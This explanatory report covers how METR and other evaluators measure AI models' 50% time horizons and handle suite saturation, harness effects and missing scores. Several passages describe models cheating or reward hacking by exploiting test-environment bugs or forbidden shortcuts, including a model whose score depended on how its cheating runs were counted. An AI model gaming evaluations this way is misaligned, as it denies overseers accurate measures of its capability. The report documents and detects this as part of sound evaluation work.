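# How third-party capability evaluations cope with AI models released after their task suites were built

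## What a third-party capability evaluation is and how it measures a model

In a third-party capability evaluation, an organisation outside an AI company measures what the company's models can do. The evaluator runs each new model on a task suite, a fixed collection of tasks with scoring rules, and compares the results with those of earlier models. AI companies test their own models too, but they have a stake in the outcome, so policymakers and the public also want independent figures.

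The best known of these evaluators is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. It began in 2023, when its staff left another AI safety nonprofit, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express. METR measures how well models carry out long technical tasks on their own. It has tested some models with companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which give it free computing credits but don't pay it, and it tests some others independently after their release.

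The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how far models can get in breaking into simulated computer networks, among other things. It also develops Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework that METR (2026) describes as widely adopted. Epoch AI, a research organisation, works mostly from scores on many benchmarks (a common name for task suites), which it combines into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also republishes METR's figures, as its *METR Time Horizons* explains.

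The results have a mixed audience. Many AI developers have committed to using capability measurements when they decide what safeguards a model needs. Investors and AI researchers follow METR's chart of progress closely, and the chart helped to start the campaign for slowing AI development, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recount in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Evaluators also borrow from one another: METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic relied on the company's own version of Epoch's index, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

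Third-party evaluators are only partly independent of AI companies. Company policy determines how much access groups like METR get, as Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

### The tasks, the harness and the human baselines

METR's tasks are self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each consists of written instructions, usually some starting files, and a program that scores the answer automatically. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled the first suite of 170 tasks from three sources:

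- HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks that take a person between one minute and 30 hours. One of them asks for a script that converts data from one format to another by working out the rules from examples, which takes about an hour.
- RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. In one, the solver gets a language model whose internal word representations someone has scrambled, and has to repair it.
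- The authors wrote 66 very short tasks of one to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files probably holds a password. They needed these to get any reading at all on early models like GPT-2.

David Rein, one of the METR researchers behind the suite, told Filan in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that it focuses on software for three reasons: the dangers METR worries about most depend on skill in programming, hacking and AI research; AI developers concentrate on the same fields; and a computer can check the answers. Automatic checking limits what the tasks can cover. Kwa and colleagues point out that their tasks involve no dealings with other people or agents, rarely punish a single mistake and leave little room for judgement. They also found that models did worse on "messier" tasks than their length would predict.

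A language model by itself only produces text. To let it work on a computer, evaluators use a harness (many sources say "scaffold"), software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. In METR's basic harness, the model writes a command, the harness executes it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit, such as the token budget, which is the most text it may read and write in one attempt. Evaluators adjust the harness, prompts and settings to bring out what a model can do. This is called elicitation, and it can change scores a great deal. Kwa and colleagues put only limited effort into elicitation, so they regarded their results as a reasonable lower bound on what the models can do.

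METR measures a task's difficulty by its human baseline, which is the time skilled people took to complete it. For the first suite, METR collected over 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, from professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. On the HCAST tasks, they worked in the same environment as the models and earned bonuses for finishing and for speed. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow person does not dominate the result. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

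These times are less precise than they look. Only 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, and dropping the failures makes hard tasks appear shorter than they are. For 21 tasks, METR had no baseline and its researchers estimated the time. In the larger, 228-task suite that METR adopted in January 2026, Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of tasks as having an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. The times also depend on who does the task. Contractors took five to 18 times as long to make some repairs to METR's code as the staff who maintained it, so an hour on METR's scale is best read as an hour for a capable newcomer.

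In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the models' scores by 28–47%. The estimated pace of progress changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. Errors in the human times shift all models' scores together, so they affect comparisons over time less than they affect any single model's score.

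### The 50% time horizon

METR combines human completion times and the model's successes into one number, the 50% time horizon. This is how long humans take to complete tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time.

To find a model's time horizon, METR first times people on each task. It then runs the model on every task, about eight times in the original paper and six in the procedure that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass threshold that represents human performance. The model almost always succeeds on tasks that take people a few seconds, and it succeeds less often as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs between 1 and 0, to this decline. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of human time, so every doubling of task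 length is an equal step. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

As a formula:

P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the horizon and b is the slope, which determines how fast success drops as tasks lengthen. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the probability of success is one half, whatever the slope. Fitting the curve means finding the h and b that best match the observed passes and fails. METR gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks.

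A model with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, a realistic value for the models in the original paper, has about a 77% chance of succeeding at a 30-minute task. The task is a quarter as long as the horizon, so the difference of the logarithms is 2 and the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)). For an eight-hour task, the difference is −2 and the probability is about 23%.

The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for the model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes and rises nearly in a straight line elsewhere. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch matters less for recent models,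 which have horizons of hours, than it did for the models of 2023 and 2024.

### What the horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task by the time a human expert needs to complete it. It does not mean, as people often assume, that the AI can work unattended for two hours. An AI agent (a model working through a harness) is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, so it may finish well before two hours have passed. Combining separate small tasks does not make a longer one. By METR's definition, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times.

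A model can also solve tasks longer than its horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in the original paper and solved several tasks of over four hours. The 50% success rate describes tasks near the horizon as a group, not each task individually, because length explains only part of what makes a task hard for a given model. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

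The figure holds for the kind of task METR uses and may be far off for others. A later METR note by one of the 2025 paper's main authors put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because the models were poor at interpreting images.

A model that succeeds half the time is not much use to someone who wants to delegate work, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. This is the length t at which b × log₂(h/t) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. With a slope of 0.6, t is about a fifth of h, so the model with a two-hour 50% horizon has an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. The 80% figure is not separate evidence, since both horizons come from the same two fitted numbers. If a model gets better at very hard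 tasks, the fitted curve flattens, and its 80% horizon can go down.

METR does not report a 99% horizon. On the curve just described, it would be around 36 seconds, and it is hard to design tasks that short and to time people doing them. METR estimates in the same note that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

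### Why new models outrun a suite

The 50% horizon has a milder version of the same problem. To measure it well, an evaluator needs many tasks of about that length, some that the model solves and some that it fails. In the logistic model, the information one run adds about h is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. That product is 0.25 for a task at the horizon and just under 0.05 for a task the model passes 95% of the time, so an evaluator needs about five runs on the easier task to learn as much as from one at the horizon. If the model passes every task, the data set no upper limit on h.

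A task suite is saturated when the best models solve nearly everything in it. It can then no longer distinguish between those models or give an upper bound on what they can do. A suite can be saturated at scores below 100%, because some tasks contain errors that make them unsolvable.

Every stronger model shifts the informative region towards longer tasks, which a suite has fewest of because they are the most expensive to build and to time people on. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the tasks behind its original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less. The shortage of longer tasks had already made the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, less precise. METR put the model's horizon at about four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. Earlier intervals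 had extended about a factor of two in each direction, but the upper bound of this one is more than four times the estimate. In April 2026, Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. METR enlarged its suite in January 2026 and in November added tasks that take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

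### Three ways a result can be partial

Sometimes a model has no score because the evaluator has not run it or has no estimate that it is willing to publish. After its May 2026 update, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. Setting up access and a suitable harness takes work, and METR does not promise to cover every release. A missing score is not evidence that a model is more or less capable. METR warns readers against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

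In other cases the model runs without trouble but solves nearly all the tasks, so the evaluator can state little more than a lower bound on its capability. METR's page, for example, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite it had when the notice was written. Running the same tasks more times does not help much, so the evaluator has to find harder ones.

The scores may also be unreliable because a model may exploit a bug in the test environment or use a strategy that the task forbids. METR calls this cheating or reward hacking. It searches the records of runs for cheating, both with language models and by hand, and several people review the suspicious runs before METR finalizes the scores. Cheating makes a score harder to interpret than saturation does, because it can invalidate even the lower bound on the model's capability. Counting a cheating run as a pass credits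 the model with work it did not do, but counting it as a failure may underrate the model, which might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut.

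## Getting a new model to run: access, harness and models left without a score

METR keeps a dated log of the models it adds to its time-horizon page. In the first five months of 2026, it added GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and, on May 8, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That was still the latest entry at the start of September, when Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 had no time horizon.

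METR does not explain these three gaps individually, but gives limited capacity as its general reason. It prioritizes evaluations that help assess risks from autonomous AI, and occasionally picks a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. It publishes a horizon once the model is public and it has an estimate it trusts. A gap may therefore mean that METR never started evaluating the model, is still working on it, or finished but did not trust the result.

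OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also missing from the log in September, although METR's *Progress Report* (2026) records that METR had evaluated it before deployment. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports estimates for the model from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, presents METR's results for newer public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these models included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

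### Access and providers

An evaluation starts with getting the model to respond properly. Evaluators reach most models through an API, which lets their software send text to the model and receive its output. If the model is not yet public, METR has to set up access controls and debug unfamiliar API behavior in a short time. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had API access for 10 business days. A time-horizon measurement alone typically takes at least one to two weeks, so one serious fault could leave too little time to finish it.

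METR says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and free tokens (units of text that companies otherwise charge for). It does not list xAI, but it scored xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, so a model can get a time horizon without such an arrangement.

Anyone can download open-weight models, but few evaluators run the largest ones on their own machines, so they rent access from a hosting company. METR looks for a provider that runs the model stably and correctly and keeps no data. Data retention matters because METR's tasks are private, and if the text of a task leaked into training data, later models might have seen the answer.

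Finding a provider that serves a model correctly can be hard. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* tested several open-weight models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, keeping everything else the same and averaging four runs. Every model's score varied with the provider. Some providers refused requests because of rate limits, and others returned empty or truncated answers or allowed shorter outputs than they advertised. One provider did not receive the setting for how much gpt-oss-120b should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

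The experiment overstates the effect on published scores, because requests that still failed after up to three retries counted as wrong answers. Epoch AI normally clears such errors before it reports scores on its own site. But clearing them takes time, and the faults are worst for new models, which evaluators are in the greatest hurry to test. Providers served GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Evaluators could use the developer's own service as a reference, but it often has weaker data security than other providers, which makes it unattractive for private tasks.

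Even the choice of interface to a single company's model can change its score. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, from using its newer interface instead of the one that most providers support. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 percentage points on another benchmark, tau-bench. Both companies have an interest in evaluators using their interfaces, but their figures show how an evaluator could underrate a model without seeing any error message.

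These difficulties may help to explain why METR added no open-weight models to its log from February to May 2026. In 2025 it had added open-weight DeepSeek, Qwen, gpt-oss and Kimi models, but every model it added in those four months came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. METR does not give a reason, and limited capacity would explain the change equally well. As a result, readers could not tell from the log in mid-2026 how far open-weight models were behind.

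### Why a day of computing takes one to two weeks

Once a model responds reliably, METR elicits its capabilities on a small development set of tasks. At this stage METR chooses the harness and fixes spurious failures, such as the model formatting its commands in a way the harness cannot read. The score is based on a separate, larger test set. If an evaluator adjusted the harness until the model passed the scored tasks, the score would partly measure those adjustments.

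METR then starts six independent runs of each test task, about 1,000 in all. Many can run in parallel, so the batch should take about a day.

METR often has to restart runs because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Many of these faults appear only after the runs have started. Someone then has to work out whether the model or a fault in the setup caused a failure, fix any such fault, and rerun the affected tasks.

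Infrastructure faults can be common even at a large AI company. Engineers at Anthropic found that as many as 6% of tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a command-line benchmark, were failing because of errors in their computing cluster. Most of these errors were unrelated to the model's ability. The cluster guaranteed each task its specified computing resources but killed the task if it used more.

If errors like these caused 6% of METR's runs to fail at random and nobody noticed, the measured success rate would be 50% at the task length where the model's true success rate was 53%. With a slope of 0.6, that length is about 14% below the true horizon, so a two-hour horizon would be measured as roughly one hour and 44 minutes. The underestimate would probably be larger in practice, because long runs have more opportunities to hit an error and a strong model's horizon depends largely on long tasks.

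An evaluator can also drop the tasks it cannot get to work. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reported results for o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. This avoids counting broken runs as failures, but the score then covers a slightly different set of tasks.

After the runs finish, METR checks whether the model had a large enough token budget, since a model that was cut off might have succeeded with more. METR then searches the runs for cheating and has people review the suspicious ones before it calculates the horizon. People do much of this work, so faster computers would not shorten it.

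Evaluators sometimes correct their measurements after publishing them. On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the curve fitting that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The mistake had affected its measurements, although nothing was wrong with the runs.

METR says it is working to make the process faster. It has released Hawk, its platform for running large-scale evaluations in the cloud, as open-source software, and at least one government unit uses it. A shared platform can spare evaluators from building the same infrastructure twice, but they still have to understand each new model.

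### How much the harness changes the score

METR moved from Vivaria, software it had built in 2023, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. To test the effect of the change, it ran five models on the original task suite in both systems. The table gives the horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 6.0 (2.8–12.4) | −35% |
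| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29–94) | 59 (27–114) | +5% |
| o3 | 94 (49–171) | 78 (39–150) | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56–247) | 164 (71–437) | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104–1,285) | 270 (106–1,258) | −7% |

All the intervals overlap heavily, but this is weak evidence about whether the software matters. The intervals mostly reflect how much a horizon would change if METR had drawn different tasks, and both systems used the same tasks. METR therefore compared each model's two scores task by task with a paired t-test, which removes the effect of differences in task difficulty. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, while the other three models showed no significant difference.

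Claude Sonnet 4.5's 34% rise was not significant, although o3's smaller 17% drop was. The test uses the average score over all tasks, while a strong model's horizon depends heavily on a small number of long ones. A few lucky passes on long tasks can raise the horizon a lot while barely changing the average. The rise from 122 to 164 minutes is therefore weak evidence that Inspect suited Claude Sonnet 4.5 better.

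METR concludes that GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the harness, including its prompts, and that for some reason they performed slightly better with Vivaria's. It found no systematic pattern in the tasks. The average was higher with Vivaria on 51 tasks and with Inspect on 31, but the difference was significant on only three individual tasks. With about 170 tasks and the usual 5% threshold, chance could produce that many.

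The difference also shrank on the enlarged task suite. METR ran three models on it in both systems. From Vivaria to Inspect, o3's score went from 116 minutes to 119, GPT-4o's from six to five, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 56 to 57. For these models, the change of system mattered much less than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

A more common complaint is that METR's harnesses are too simple. Many programmers use models through Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which each company has put much work into adapting to its own models. If these tools bring out more ability than METR's harnesses do, METR's time horizon estimates are too low.

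METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a direct test of this. METR's default harnesses are ReAct, which is the basic loop of commands and results, and Triframe. Before each action, Triframe has one copy of the model give strategic advice, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals, then carries out only the best-rated one. Codex is a simple loop with a better tool for editing files. In Claude Code, the main model can also start helper agents to search through code or plan. Both products give the model far more elaborate instructions than METR's harnesses do, including to keep to-do lists.

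METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 with its ReAct harness and GPT-5 with its Triframe harness. Preliminary measurements suggested that each model did better with that harness than with METR's other one. The researcher then ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, on the enlarged task suite. Where Claude Code or Codex did much worse than METR's harness, the researcher read the records to look for technical faults. In some runs, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and METR rescored those runs.

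Neither Claude Code nor Codex was clearly better than the harness it was compared with. METR compared the horizons by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the data at random many times and recalculating the result each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the redraws. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which leans towards METR's own harness but is not statistically significant.

The records may explain why products that programmers like did not raise the scores. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, though no user was present. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, realized at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. On a task that allowed a limited number of queries, it repeatedly used up most of them by running a script that did not print the results. Companies build these products mainly for people who check in on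 the work, and nobody does so in METR's tests.

The comparison has some weak points. METR initially gave both harnesses the same token budget, eight million tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5, and Claude Code might need more. The researcher repeated the Claude Code test with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary horizon barely changed. GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model made for Codex, might have done better than plain GPT-5, although the researcher doubted that it would have doubled the horizon. METR's versions of both products were also still rough. Earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had shown no major improvement either, which makes the result more credible. Later models could give a different result, and METR expects to repeat the comparison from time to time.

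Epoch AI found larger effects. On SWE-bench Verified, switching the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Both this and METR's finding can be true, because Epoch's figures are the largest gaps between any of the harnesses compared, while METR compared two reasonable choices for each model. A competent simple harness may do about as well as an elaborate one, while a badly matched one does much worse. The setup matters less on question-answering benchmarks. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss averaged between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond, depending on the prompt and temperature (a setting for how random the output is). With 198 questions, the sampling error alone is about three percentage points in either direction, so a spread of that size could be noise.

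The right harness depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A standard harness makes models easier to compare, while a leading product comes closer to showing the most a model can do. Adjusting the harness for each model also risks tuning it to the test. Epoch AI keeps its settings consistent across models in the evaluations it runs itself. METR chooses a harness for each model after trials on the development set, which favors a good estimate of capability over strict comparability.

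### Old models that can no longer be run

Old models can also be left without a score on a new suite. When METR adopted its enlarged suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had a horizon on the original one. METR gives three reasons. Companies had withdrawn some models from public use. Others, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, would have needed major changes to the harness because they predate the way current models call tools. The rest were far from the frontier when they came out, so new scores for them were unlikely to change the trend.

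METR ran the new tasks on o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 before OpenAI withdrew the models, so both have a time horizon based on those tasks. The runs used Vivaria, the older software.

The losses include frontier models, which were the best available when they appeared and which METR uses for its trend. The original data had 17 frontier models and the new data has 11. To draw a trend back to 2019, METR had to combine the new estimates with the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The combined data gives a doubling time of 196.5 days, compared with 195.8 on the original suite.

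This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both trends include the same three early scores, and points at the far end of a line strongly affect its slope. METR has scores from both suites for the period since 2023, and its doubling time for that period is about a fifth shorter with the new suite. The long-run doubling time hardly changed. It is therefore better evidence that horizons have grown quickly since 2019 than of how fast they are growing now.

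Once a model is no longer available, evaluators can still rescore saved records of old runs if they find a scoring error, but they can't test the model on tasks created since. Only the developer can restore access to a closed model. An open-weight model remains available to anyone who kept a copy, though the evaluator may still have to adapt the harness to it.

### Reading a chart with missing models

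Readers can't infer a model's strength from a missing time horizon. GPT-5.5 had no horizon in METR's log, while Claude Mythos Preview had the longest. But in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of expert-level cybersecurity tasks and Mythos Preview on 68.6%, according to R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5*. The difference is within the uncertainty, so the two models performed about equally on these tasks.

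METR ran GPT-5.5 on a different test, in which six models had up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that volunteers had already heavily optimized. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. METR could evidently run GPT-5.5, so inability to operate the model is an unlikely explanation for its missing horizon.

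Claude Opus 4.7 was not obviously weak either. It scored 154.1 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 158.3 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic calculated the index from only 11 benchmarks, so differences of a few points mean little.

If an evaluator skips models at random, the trend line becomes less precise but not biased. Gaps can bias the trend when a model's chance of getting a score depends on how strong it is.

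Suppose the best model's horizon is two hours in January, four in May, eight in September and 16 the following January, so that it doubles every four months. The evaluator cannot get a trustworthy estimate for the last model because the suite has too few long tasks. If it leaves that model out and fits a line to the other three, the doubling time is still four months, though the latest score is four months old. But suppose a competitor released a model with a horizon of 10 hours in the same month as the unscored one. The competitor's model then counts as the frontier, and the fitted doubling time rises to about five months, so progress appears to slow only because the best model has no score.

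When Mythos Preview reached the limits of the suite, METR still published its estimate, with a warning. This avoids this bias but adds a very uncertain data point. A delayed score has a similar effect to a missing one, but only until it arrives.

METR's rule of publishing horizons only for public models also leaves out the models that companies use internally. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 that the public frontier was at about 12 hours, and judged that companies' internal models were probably at 16 hours or more. A chart of public models can therefore lag behind what AI companies have, even if it is accurate for the models customers can use.

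Unreleased models can also change an estimate of the pace of progress. METR's November study of Anthropic included several whose training runs ended between July and October 2026. The Indian Express reports that the study found the company's scores on its version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from a single jump at Mythos. An earlier estimate, made without Anthropic's latest internal models, was about 1.7, which is well inside the new interval. The extra models therefore changed the estimate less than the shape of the curve, which now showed a sustained rise instead of one jump.

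## Enlarging the task suite: METR's Time Horizon 1.1

At the end of January 2026, METR replaced its original task suite, TH1, with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). The strongest models were passing most of the original tasks, and few of those tasks took people a full working day. METR also switched to the Inspect software at the same time, but this change had only a small effect on the scores.

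| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| HCAST tasks | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench tasks | 7 | 5 |
| Very short tasks (under a minute) | 66 | 66 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more with a measured human time | 6 | 5 |

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The added tasks all came from HCAST rather than being designed for the new models. METR had left them out of the first suite, but they had since passed its quality checks.

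The tasks that METR removed or altered mostly had confusing instructions, errors in the scoring program, or an easy way to cheat. A scoring program that rejects correct answers lowers every model's score, while an easy shortcut raises the scores of the models that take it. Of the 53 updated tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 a new human time, and 13 both. METR left 102 of the original tasks unchanged. If these include all 66 very short tasks, only 36 of the longer ones carried over unchanged.

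The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31, and the other 26 have estimated times. In a later analysis of its methods, METR (2026) compared estimates with measured times on tasks that had both, and found that about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time. A task estimated at 12 hours could easily take three hours or 48.

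When estimates of task length are this noisy, the highest ones tend to be too high, so METR thinks most of its longest tasks are probably shorter than listed. As a check, it counted every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task, and recent models' horizons fell by 10–15%. The long horizons therefore don't depend on a few gross overestimates. The check doesn't correct overestimates below eight hours, such as a task listed at six hours that really takes two.

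### How the scores moved

The table shows the seven models for which METR's announcement gives horizons on both suites. Horizons are in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
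| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Six of the seven new estimates lie inside the old confidence intervals, and the seventh, for the later GPT-4, is just below its interval. This is a weak test, because the intervals allow for an entirely new sample of tasks, while the two suites share most of their tasks.

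METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. Its reruns of older models support this. Whichever software METR used, o3's horizon was longer on the new tasks than on the old ones, GPT-4o's was shorter, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was nearly the same.

The new tasks also changed how the models compare. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old suite and 1.5 times on the new one. All three Anthropic models in the table gained less than o3 and GPT-5. With five models this may be chance, but anyone who used the old scores to judge one company's lead over another would have been relying partly on the choice of tasks.

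The clearest improvement was in the precision of estimates for the most capable models. The upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. With more long tasks, the results depend less on which ones the suite happens to include. But METR's intervals treat every human completion time as exact, even though the share of long tasks with a measured time fell from six in 14 to five in 31. The true uncertainty therefore probably shrank less than the intervals did.

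### Why the trend became steeper

For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on TH1 to 131 on TH1.1, though the two sets of models are largely the same. METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress, which slightly understates the change. A 21% shorter doubling time makes growth 26% faster, with 2.8 doublings a year instead of 2.2. Horizons grow about 6.9-fold a year on the new suite, compared with 4.6-fold on the old one.

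The horizon grows faster on the new suite mostly because older models score lower on it. Between the GPT-4 of March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old suite and 6.5 times on the new one. GPT-4's lower score on the new suite accounts for about four fifths of the difference, and Claude Opus 4.5's higher score accounts for the rest.

GPT-4's horizon is also the hardest to estimate. The estimates of three to nine minutes lie in a range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for models. When difficulty barely changes with length, a small difference in success rate moves the 50% point a long way. For some models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, their own curve, which allows for this flatter range, gave estimates outside METR's confidence intervals. GPT-4's fall from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 may therefore reflect only a small difference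 in its performance on the two suites.

METR explains the steeper trend by suggesting that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It had no rigid rule for selecting tasks, so the distribution could have shifted unintentionally. METR considers the new suite better overall and accepts that it measures a slightly different quantity.

A horizon always refers to a particular distribution of tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian's definition makes explicit. Changing the distribution can therefore change a model's horizon even if the model stays the same.

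Suppose a model passes 70% of two-hour programming tasks and 30% of two-hour cybersecurity tasks. On a suite with equal numbers of each, it passes half of the two-hour tasks, so its horizon is two hours. The evaluator then adds programming tasks until they make up three quarters of the suite. The model now passes 60% of the two-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.6, its horizon rises to about 3.2 hours, even though the model is no better than before and all the human times are correct.

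A change like this would not affect the trend if it raised every model's horizon by the same percentage. Kwa and colleagues relied on this in the original paper, arguing that the trend is more trustworthy than any single score because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks moves all models' scores in the same direction. TH1.1 shows the limits of that argument, because it lowered the old models' horizons and raised those of recent models. This would happen if the new tasks of a few minutes were harder for models than the old ones of that length, while the new tasks of several hours were easier.

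Errors in the estimated times could produce part of the same pattern. If a task that METR lists at 12 hours really takes four, every model that passes it gets too much credit, and only recent models can pass it. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, had already raised this problem with the original suite. A week before TH1.1 came out, METR (2026) published a note in which one of the original paper's main authors passed on Cunningham's warning that a systematic error in the long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

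Overestimating a model's time horizon distorts growth trends most over short periods. If Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon were 30% below its TH1.1 score, growth since the March 2023 version of GPT-4 would fall from 6.5 doublings to 6.0. Growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) would also fall by half a doubling, from 2.4 to 1.9, which is a much larger share of the total.

Most of the acceleration that some readers saw in TH1.1 comes from comparing different periods, not from the new tasks. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasted METR's old doubling time of seven months with a recent one of about three and a half, which amounts to tenfold growth a year. The seven-month figure covered the whole period since 2019. For models released since 2024, the old suite had already given a doubling time of 109 days, also about tenfold a year, and TH1.1 shortened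 this to 89 days. The post acknowledges that the fast pace could be an artifact of METR's choice of tasks, which cover the coding skills that AI companies concentrate on.

### Comparing scores from the old and new suites

Both suites give results in minutes of human time, but old and new scores aren't directly comparable. Evaluators can connect them in several ways.

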